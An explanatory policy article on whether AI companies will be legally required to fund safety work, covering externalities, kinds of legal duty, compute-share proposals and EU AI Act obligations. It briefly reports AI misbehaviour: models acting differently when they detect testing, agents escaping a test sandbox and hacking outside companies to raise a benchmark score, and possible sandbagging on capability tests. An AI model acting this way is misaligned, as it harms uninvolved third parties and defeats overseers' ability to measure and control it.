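# Will AI companies be legally required to invest in safety?

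## The question and the argument behind it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that these companies spend on finding and reducing the harm their models could do. Until recently, the companies decided for themselves how much to invest. The European Union and a few US states have now passed laws that limit that freedom. Congress has not, but many people in AI policy expect it to. If they are right, a company that invests heavily in safety today may only be doing early what all its rivals will soon have to do.

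### The companies and what they spend on

The group is small, mainly because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with over a hundred expert contributors, puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples of frontier models as of March 2025 from eight companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

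A large part of safety work is capability testing. Before a release, staff set the model tasks that show whether it could help someone do things like attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, and the company bases its release decision partly on the results. These tests have become harder to run well. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and act differently. Red-teaming is less scripted, with people or an automated system playing the attacker, looking for ways round the model's safeguards and adapting to its responses. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or limited access.

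Safety spending also covers security, monitoring and alignment research. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls, so developers pay for computer security to protect them. Monitoring means observing models in use, mostly automatically, to catch criminal customers and misbehaving models. Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers intend. It looks least like ordinary compliance, because researchers cannot yet do this reliably and companies have no finished product to buy.

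Many developers have a safety framework, a written plan for how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

Some safety work also competes with the rest of the business for the same chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, divides a company's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, so more for one use means less for the others. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a company at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of any real company. Under them, a company required to double its safety research would have to take another 5 percent of its computing power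 from serving customers or from capability research.

### Why a company may spend too little

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its AI agents had escaped the sealed environment where it was testing them and got online. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and they hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two companies that had no part in the test, and possibly others. The incident harmed OpenAI, which paused its own model training afterwards, but it also harmed the two companies, which had no say in how much OpenAI spent on containment.

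Economists call this kind of cost, which falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it, an externality. Suppose a round of testing costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would fall on the company. The testing would be worthwhile for society as a whole, but a company that considered only its own finances would skip it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem as a market failure and add that companies have less reason to invest when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Their example is non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the person depicted, who is usually neither the developer nor its customer.

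Courts could in principle make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, since victims can already sue under ordinary law. It is uncertain whether this would work for AI, because a harm may be hard to tie to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the developer, the business that built a product on the model, and the user. Even when victims win, a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is. Still, victims would bear most of the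 loss from harm on that scale.

The developers also impose risk on one another. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any company wipes out the future earnings of all of them, but each company considers only its own share of the danger it adds by going faster, which is a third if there are three equal companies. The paper calls this the hazard externality. It compares the race with an outcome in which the companies agree on the pace that is best for them as a group. Even a perfect agreement of this kind would fix only part of the problem, because the companies would still ignore losses to everyone outside the industry.

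The market does reward some safety, because customers avoid a product that embarrasses them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions about bookings. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, so competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. The developer, however, may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency and it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. The market's incentive for safety should be strongest for everyday errors,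 because the paying customer notices them, and it is much weaker when the failure harms someone other than the customer.

A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a second reason for underinvestment, separate from who bears the harm. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development should that become necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company as under "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic had given a similar reason that February for rewriting its safety policy, which originally committed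 the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the company's main justification as a collective action problem: the danger depends on what all developers do, and one that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Some caution is in order with this testimony. "Our rivals made us do it" is a convenient thing for a company to believe, and signing a call for everyone to slow down costs the signatory very little. But it fits what the economics would lead one to expect. (How the race works as a formal problem is a matter for the section on a company's incentives.)

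### Some legal vocabulary

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose information about their safety frameworks, among other things. A mandate is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can penalise someone for breaching. The usual penalty is a fine from the authority that enforces the law, normally up to a maximum set by the statute.

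A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make, and the company can later change it. Anthropic's safety policy is an example. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework", and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows five versions between February and July 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is also a voluntary commitment. It provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties.

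Laws also need to define which models they cover, and most use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its strictest category for such models. Training computation only roughly indicates capability, and it is becoming less reliable because developers now also improve their models by letting them compute for longer while they answer.

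Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The US Congress can replace the states' rules with a single national rule. It can also bar states from regulating a subject and put little in place of their rules, so a federal AI statute could leave developers with fewer duties than before.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating safety spending as an early payment runs like this:

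1. Binding rules are coming in the European Union and the United States.
2. They will require real safety work and not only documents.
3. A legal duty moves companies more than a promise does.
4. Because the law will bind rivals too, the careful company loses nothing.

So a company that invests in safety now is paying early a cost that everyone will bear.

The argument is attractive partly because even a finance director who cares only about profit could accept it. If it is right, the law will also close the gap that the externality creates, because every company will have to pay for precautions that the market does not reward. Companies could then choose only when to start.

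The first premise is part fact and part forecast. The EU and some American states already impose duties by law. The sections on European Union law and on California, New York and Illinois describe them. A federal duty is still a forecast, and a separate section covers it. There is demand for one. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, asked for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in August 2026, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. But one congressman's support does not mean that Congress will pass a law.

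The second premise depends heavily on what "require" means. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the state laws his company Anthropic supported are based on transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures and test results and reporting serious incidents. He now thinks this is not enough, and wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four kinds of risk, with the government able to block the release of a model that fails. A company could meet a disclosure rule by honestly describing a modest safety programme, but that would not meet the kind of rule Amodei proposes. The section on what it means for the law to require safety investment explains this distinction in full, and the sections on EU and state law apply it to existing duties.

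The third premise needs testing, though it can seem obvious, because a promise that customers, employees and journalists watch closely may bind a company more tightly than a law that nobody enforces. The sections on how far companies have kept their voluntary commitments, how a legal duty changes the incentives, and the evidence from mandates in practice all bear on it. The fourth premise also depends on the third, because if companies treated a legal duty as lightly as a promise, the careful company's rivals would not be spending money on safety.

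"Loses nothing", in the fourth premise, is a strong claim. It is true only if no company gains an advantage by spending less on safety than its rivals. The rules therefore have to reach all the rivals that matter, and three of the eight companies on the 2025 list are Chinese. The rules also have to cost those rivals about as much as they cost the careful company. The section on whether common rules would level competition discusses both conditions.

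Even if all four premises are granted, the size of the early payment depends on how early it is. If a company starts two years before its rivals have to, it bears the cost alone for those two years, in a business where a few months can matter. Growth in computing power is another reason to wait. In Gan's scenario a company's computing power doubles every six months, so a test that needs a fixed amount of computation will use only a quarter as large a share of it a year later. A reason to start early is that what safety researchers learn this year still protects the models of later years. In the same scenario, one year of safety research at the assumed 5 percent cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Gan chose the numbers behind this figure or fitted them to other people's judgments, so it is best read as an illustration.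 Most of that protection would also go to people outside the company. Safety work counts as an early payment in the finance director's sense only if the law will later require it and doing it now lets the company do less of it then.

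## What it means for the law to require safety investment

Laws usually require companies to do or avoid something, rather than to spend a set amount on safety. Companies then spend whatever compliance costs, which can be a great deal or almost nothing. So it is hard to judge the second premise, that the coming rules will require real safety work, without knowing what kind of duty a law would impose.

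Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the point at which they intervene in a company's work. A rule can govern how the company plans, what it does, or what comes out at the end. For AI it helps to divide the field a little further, into six kinds of duty:

- a minimum share of the company's spending or computing power that has to go to safety
- a prescribed test, which the company has to run, or let someone else run, in a way the law lays down
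- a plan that the company writes for itself and then has to follow
- disclosure, where the company has to publish certain facts or report them to an authority
- a safety result that the company has to demonstrate before it may release a model
- a duty of care, which is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm

Most statutes combine several of these.

### What each duty costs a company

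Only a minimum share directly sets the amount of investment. If a law reserved 10 percent of a frontier developer's computing power for safety research, the company would have to use it for that even if its researchers had run short of good ideas. The easiest way to comply is to relabel existing work as safety research without changing what the company does.

A law that requires a particular test makes a company spend about as much as the test costs. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed such a law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market. The government would run the programme, so the burden on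 a company would probably be mostly staff time and delay. The company could also prepare its model narrowly for that test.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that fixed tests suit general-purpose models. A regulator can test an AI-assisted car brake much as it tests any other brake, because the brake has one function, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended, changing set of uses. They do see room for narrow rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm.

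For everything else they prefer what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, where the law makes a company write a plan for controlling its own risks. Since 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to find every point in production at which they can control contamination and to set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The plant chooses the limits itself, but it has to monitor them and correct the process when a reading falls outside them. The AI equivalent is a law that makes a developer write and follow a safety framework, with the company deciding which dangerous capabilities to test for and what result would stop a release. State laws contain duties of this kind. The company has to pay for the planning, the record-keeping and whatever the plan commits it to, so it can comply more cheaply by committing to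 little.

Disclosure is usually the least expensive requirement. One form is the incident report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, found that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, while California's deadline varies with the severity of the incident. Coglianese and Lazer treat some disclosure rules as an elementary form of management-based regulation, because a company has to gather information before it can publish any, and its managers may act on what they learn. But unless the law also requires testing, a duty to publish test results costs nothing to a company that ran no tests. Lawmakers can make disclosure more demanding by having someone check it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, a bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require both transparency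 reports and independent audits.

A duty to demonstrate a safety result could cost the most, because the company has to keep spending until it passes or else give up the release. Amodei has proposed a duty of this kind, under which the government could block a model that fails outside testing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, includes a version that would apply continuously and not only at release. Each company would have to keep its risk of an irreversible AI takeover, as estimated by several outside assessors, below a ceiling of, for example, about 1 percent a month. Three companies running at that level for eighteen months would together accumulate a risk of about 42 percent. The group points out that US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

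A legal duty to achieve a safety result doesn't necessarily make a company spend money on research. Delaying a release or releasing a weaker model may be cheaper. A company can also try to influence the assessors instead of making the model safer, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to try this. It also acknowledges that a limit on near-term risk may not encourage enough long-run alignment research, presumably because such research does little to lower this month's risk estimate.

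A duty of care requires a company to spend as much on safety as a court would later consider reasonable, so the company has to guess the amount in advance. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Courts often look to common industry practice when deciding what was reasonable, so a company can comply cheaply by doing roughly what its rivals do and keeping good records. The duty therefore gives weak protection if the whole industry spends too little.

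Whether safety spending today reduces what a company must spend later depends on which of these duties becomes law. Alignment research done now should make it easier to demonstrate a safety result in a few years, but it would do little to help meet a disclosure duty. It would not reduce the spending required under a minimum share, because the share applies afresh each year. A company that spent 10 percent on safety last year would still owe 10 percent this year. Its earlier spending would only have given it an experienced team and a less abrupt adjustment.

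### Borderline cases

If the law requires a company only to follow its own safety framework, the company can comply while investing almost nothing in safety. For example, a developer whose framework promises one short round of testing before each release would comply in full by carrying out that round every time.

Coglianese and Lazer explain why a company would write such a plan. In their model, the company first decides whether to plan seriously, which costs money before anyone knows what the planning will turn up. It then decides whether to carry out the plan, and does so if the loss from carrying it out is smaller than the expected penalty for not doing so, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose serious planning shows that an AI model needs safeguards costing the company $20 million more than they bring in. The company would install them if the expected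 penalty were $30 million, but would risk the fine if it were $5 million.

However, a heavy penalty on the second decision can worsen the first. In one of their examples, a company thinks planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing something worth $1 million to it and a 10 percent chance of revealing something the regulator will force it to do at a cost of $2 million. Planning would therefore lose it $100,000 on average, even before the cost of the planning itself, so it does not plan. A law that holds AI companies to whatever they write, without setting standards for it, gives them the same reason to write less.

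Weak enforcement does not always matter. A Massachusetts law makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Using less of a chemical often saves money, so the law mainly had to make factories look for ways to do it. Some AI safety work is also in a company's financial interest, such as fixing errors that annoy paying customers. Most work on catastrophic risks is not, because the company would bear only a small part of the harm. Coglianese and Lazer think companies most often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to follow through, so the regulator has to enforce both.

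The regulator needs people who can tell a good safety plan from a poor one. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant it oversaw, but congressional auditors found in 2002 that these inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' safety plans. Outside reviewers may help. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

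An optional code can also create costs. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one accepted way to meet duties under the AI Act. A company may decline to sign the Code, but the duties are mandatory, so it would then have to satisfy the regulator some other way. It seems fair to count spending under such a code as legally required up to the cost of the cheapest alternative the regulator would accept, and to count anything beyond that as voluntary.

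A signed accord is not a legal requirement, even if someone calls it "morally binding". The phrase means that breaking the promise would be wrong, and perhaps embarrassing, but no authority could fine a company for it. The White House Accord has this status, though Congress could make its terms mandatory by writing them into a statute.

### Fixing the amount by law

No law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to set a minimum share of spending or computing power for safety. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets one. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted federal statute in August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The House and Senate bills described above centre on testing, audits and reports. So many AI bills are pending in state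 legislatures that one may include a spending share, but the idea has appeared mostly in company pledges and policy papers.

The best-known pledge came from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including spare capacity between the quarterly budget rounds. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment,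 but Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

The wording of the pledge made it hard to hold OpenAI to its promise. One source told Kahn that there was never a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, a fifth of what it had at the start is only 5 percent of what it has a year later. A statute would have to specify what the percentage applies to, over what period the company must reach it, and what happens if it falls behind.

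In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to the summary in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). That share applies only to research and development, not to everything a company does, and it covers ethical use as well as safety. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a company puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. A third of the combined research total would be about 18 percent of all its computing power, more than three times what safety receives in the scenario.

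The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenarios of very rapid AI progress, has the most detailed plan. It would require a frontier developer to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research done in the open. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Slowing development is one of the plan's stated aims. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, which the group considers low enough to tolerate even if companies in effect spent it all on capability. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the split.

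The group wrote its proposals in about a week and acknowledges several problems with them. A company could meet the customer minimum and still speed up its research, for instance by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data and send the data back, or by training on records of what customers did. The group would ban both. Companies might also make their models underperform on the capability tests that the government would use to adjust the minimums. Finally, a constant percentage would gain most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with the safety work.

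### Who gives up the computing power

Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, a single company running at full speed devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may not take more than a fixed amount of service from customers or delay any advance by more than a year.

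At full speed the company needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Danger rises along the way and has two parts. Every month of running a model at a given level of capability carries some risk, and so does every step up to a higher level. Safety research builds up knowledge that shrinks both parts in the same proportion. As a formula, the danger in a given month is

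(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the risk per month at the current level, *k* is the risk per unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding this up over the whole period gives a total hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Each additional unit of computing power adds less to what a company learns about safety. Gan assumes that when safety research receives 5 percent of a company's computing power, half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share. Doubling that share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

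If the computing power comes from what customers would have used, every advance still arrives on its original date, but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each dangerous level, but the company also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models. Halving capability research postpones the finish by only about four months, partly because the company's computing power keeps growing.

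Whether the computing power for extra safety work should come only from serving customers or also from capability research depends largely on what happens to the chips once capability research has finished. If they can all switch to serving customers, delaying the finish sacrifices a lot, so the computing power should come from serving customers. If none of them can, delay sacrifices little, and capability research should contribute too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers get 63.5 percent of computing power after the finish. The answer also depends on how the company divides its computing power at the start. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent, it should contribute whatever happens to the chips later.

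Anthropic, at least, may be past that point. Gan cites the company's accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, extra safety research should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could still be lower than 64 percent.

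The paper's main risk figures are for the case where customers bear the burden of safety research. The regulator lets them lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, devoting a constant share of nearly 15 percent of computing power to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss of service. In that case, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Early research works better because what researchers learn protects against all the later danger, and because diverting computing power takes less service from customers while the models are weaker.

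If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. These figures are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent, a figure adapted from the same example. The total hazard *H* falls by roughly half from either starting point because of that assumed productivity. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches the top level. In a version where the danger continues, a constant safety share of about 15 percent leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

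Where the computing power for safety comes from matters for drafting a law, whatever the probabilities. A statute could require a company to devote 15 percent of its computing power to safety and let it decide what to cut. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company values computing power more for research than for the revenue it could earn by selling it to customers. A company with those priorities would probably take the extra computing power from customers rather than from capability research. The White House Accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research, so it leaves this question open.

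### Telling safety research from capability research

An inspector can count chips, and a cloud provider can see whether the chips are training a model or serving one. It is much harder to tell whether a training run is for safety or capability, and often it is for both. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do damage and also makes it a better product. A company can truthfully book this as safety research, because the work does reduce harm. But if lawmakers set a minimum share for safety to shift effort away from capability, counting such work in full would defeat that purpose.

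Gan's model gives some idea of how much this matters. Gan tests 13 assumptions about how safety research might work and calculates how well a regulator could do by fixing constant shares in advance. With the baseline allowance, not knowing which assumption is true raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points when safety work has no effect on capability. When safety work does advance capability, the increase can be as much as 5.9 points, because the regulator had room for more safety research than the rule provides. The regulator could eliminate this increase by finding out whether safety work advances capability, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

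Companies do not yet keep the records needed to answer the question. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety, but Gan notes that the figure covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. The company says in its filing that it assesses its computing power as a whole, not by individual task.

The AI Futures Project would discourage companies from using the safety share for capability research by making them publish the results of everything they run on it and, by default, the code as well. A company that did capability research with the share would then pay the whole cost of work that its competitors could also use. But companies would keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter. The group would allow some exceptions, such as for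 code that reveals how a model is built, and let auditors approve others case by case. It also takes seriously an alternative in which auditors estimate how much a company would gain from using its safety findings in its own models, and the government adjusts the minimum to match. It recommends a trial now with a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent, partly because the publication rules still need working out.

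## What European Union law already requires

The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act became law on 1 August 2024. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine companies that breach them. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The first premise of the early-payment argument therefore holds for the EU, but it is harder to say how much safety work the duties require.

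### Which models the Act covers

The Act applies to any company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Putting a model on the market includes offering it for download or selling access to it online. It can also include using the model internally when the company needs it to provide a service to others.

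*Article 53* of the European Commission's consolidated text sets basic duties for every such company. The company must document how it built and tested the model, and show the authorities the records on request. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. It also needs a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative inside it. Most of these duties are to disclose information, so a company that had tested very little could largely comply by documenting how little it had done.

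The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is, roughly, a danger that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society as a whole. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable, and it can change the threshold.

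A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, despite the computation that went into it. If the Commission agrees, the safety duties end. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

More companies may want to use this exit as training runs grow. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that the duties would bind only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold or find better criteria. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026.

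### The four safety duties

For models with systemic risk, *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, adds four duties. The developer has to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
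- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity

Under these duties, a company has to mitigate the systemic risks it finds as well as document them. But Article 55 doesn't specify what "adequate" security involves, such as how many engineers to hire, and it sets no level of risk at which a company has to hold back a release. It also doesn't require research as such, so a developer could probably meet all four duties with existing methods, without paying for the long-run alignment research that more capable models may need.

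### How binding the Code of Practice is

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to supply much of the missing detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

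A company that signs this chapter commits to writing and following a safety framework. The framework must define tiers of risk, explain which risks the company would accept and why, and describe the safeguards required at each tier. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example whenever training computation reaches a certain amount. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and start the assessment again, so on paper it can't just publish a bad result and release the model anyway.

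However, the company defines acceptable risk itself, which gives it a reason to set a lenient standard, as Coglianese and Lazer describe. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the framework to be "state-of-theart", so a company that promised much less than its best rivals would struggle to show that it complied. Like a duty of care, this requirement helps only while at least one leading company is ambitious about safety.

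Of the eight frontier companies listed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including these three, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta signed none of it, saying the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent aren't on the Commission's list either.

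If a company that didn't sign puts such a model on the EU market, Article 55 requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether those means are good enough. In practice, the company has to design its own scheme and argue that it satisfies each duty. Signatories avoid most of that work. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, when the first signatures came in, that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

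Complying without signing the Code is probably not much cheaper than signing it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so this is an informed reading but not an official statement. If Mätzler is right, the Office also measures companies that rejected the Code against it. Most of the cost of the safety chapter would then come from the law itself, and signing would mainly determine how a company proves that it complies. That would change if the Commission accepted a much less demanding approach from a company such as Meta, but no such decision appears to be public.

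### One model from training to release

Suppose a Californian company that has signed the Code trains a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It starts on 4 January 2027, trains at a steady pace for 90 days, and plans to release the model in the EU on 1 June.

| When | What the developer has to do | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 January | Notify the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Act |
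| By 15 February | Finish and confirm its safety framework | Code |
| Throughout training | Run lighter tests at the chosen points | Code |
| Throughout training | Protect the model against theft and keep track of serious incidents | Act and Code |
| April and May | Evaluate the finished model, including by adversarial testing, and mitigate the systemic risks | Act, with the steps set out in the Code |
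| Before 1 June | Appoint an EU representative, complete the documentation, adopt a copyright policy and prepare the training data summary | Act |
| Around release | Report to the AI Office on the measures it has taken | Code |
| After 1 June | Monitor the model in use and repeat the full assessment when the Code's conditions for doing so are met | Code |
| After 1 June | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Act |

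The two weeks for notification seem to begin on 4 January at the latest. The model passes 10^25 FLOP only after 30 days, in early February, but a company that has planned a run three times that size knows from the start that the model will pass it. The Code then requires the company to confirm its framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release.

The full assessment is the most likely cause of delay. The company has about eight weeks for it between the end of training and the planned release. If testers found in mid-May that the model gave real help with making a biological weapon, the company would have to add safeguards and assess the model again, and would probably miss the 1 June release date.

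A company that hadn't signed the Code would have the same duties under the Act, but it would need its own steps for meeting them and would have to convince the Commission that they were adequate. A customer who later adapted the model would usually have none of these duties. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, which for this model means more than 10^25 FLOP.

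### Powers and fines

In the first year, a company that ignored these duties risked little. The AI Office couldn't yet enforce them, and it had said it would treat signatories still putting the Code into practice as acting in good faith. During that year, EU institutions wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried them, but could only ask for it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August 2026.

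The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. So a company with a sound safety programme could still be fined for obstructing an inquiry.

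Before the Commission orders a company to do something, the two sides usually hold a structured dialogue. The company can voluntarily offer commitments, which the Commission can then declare legally binding.

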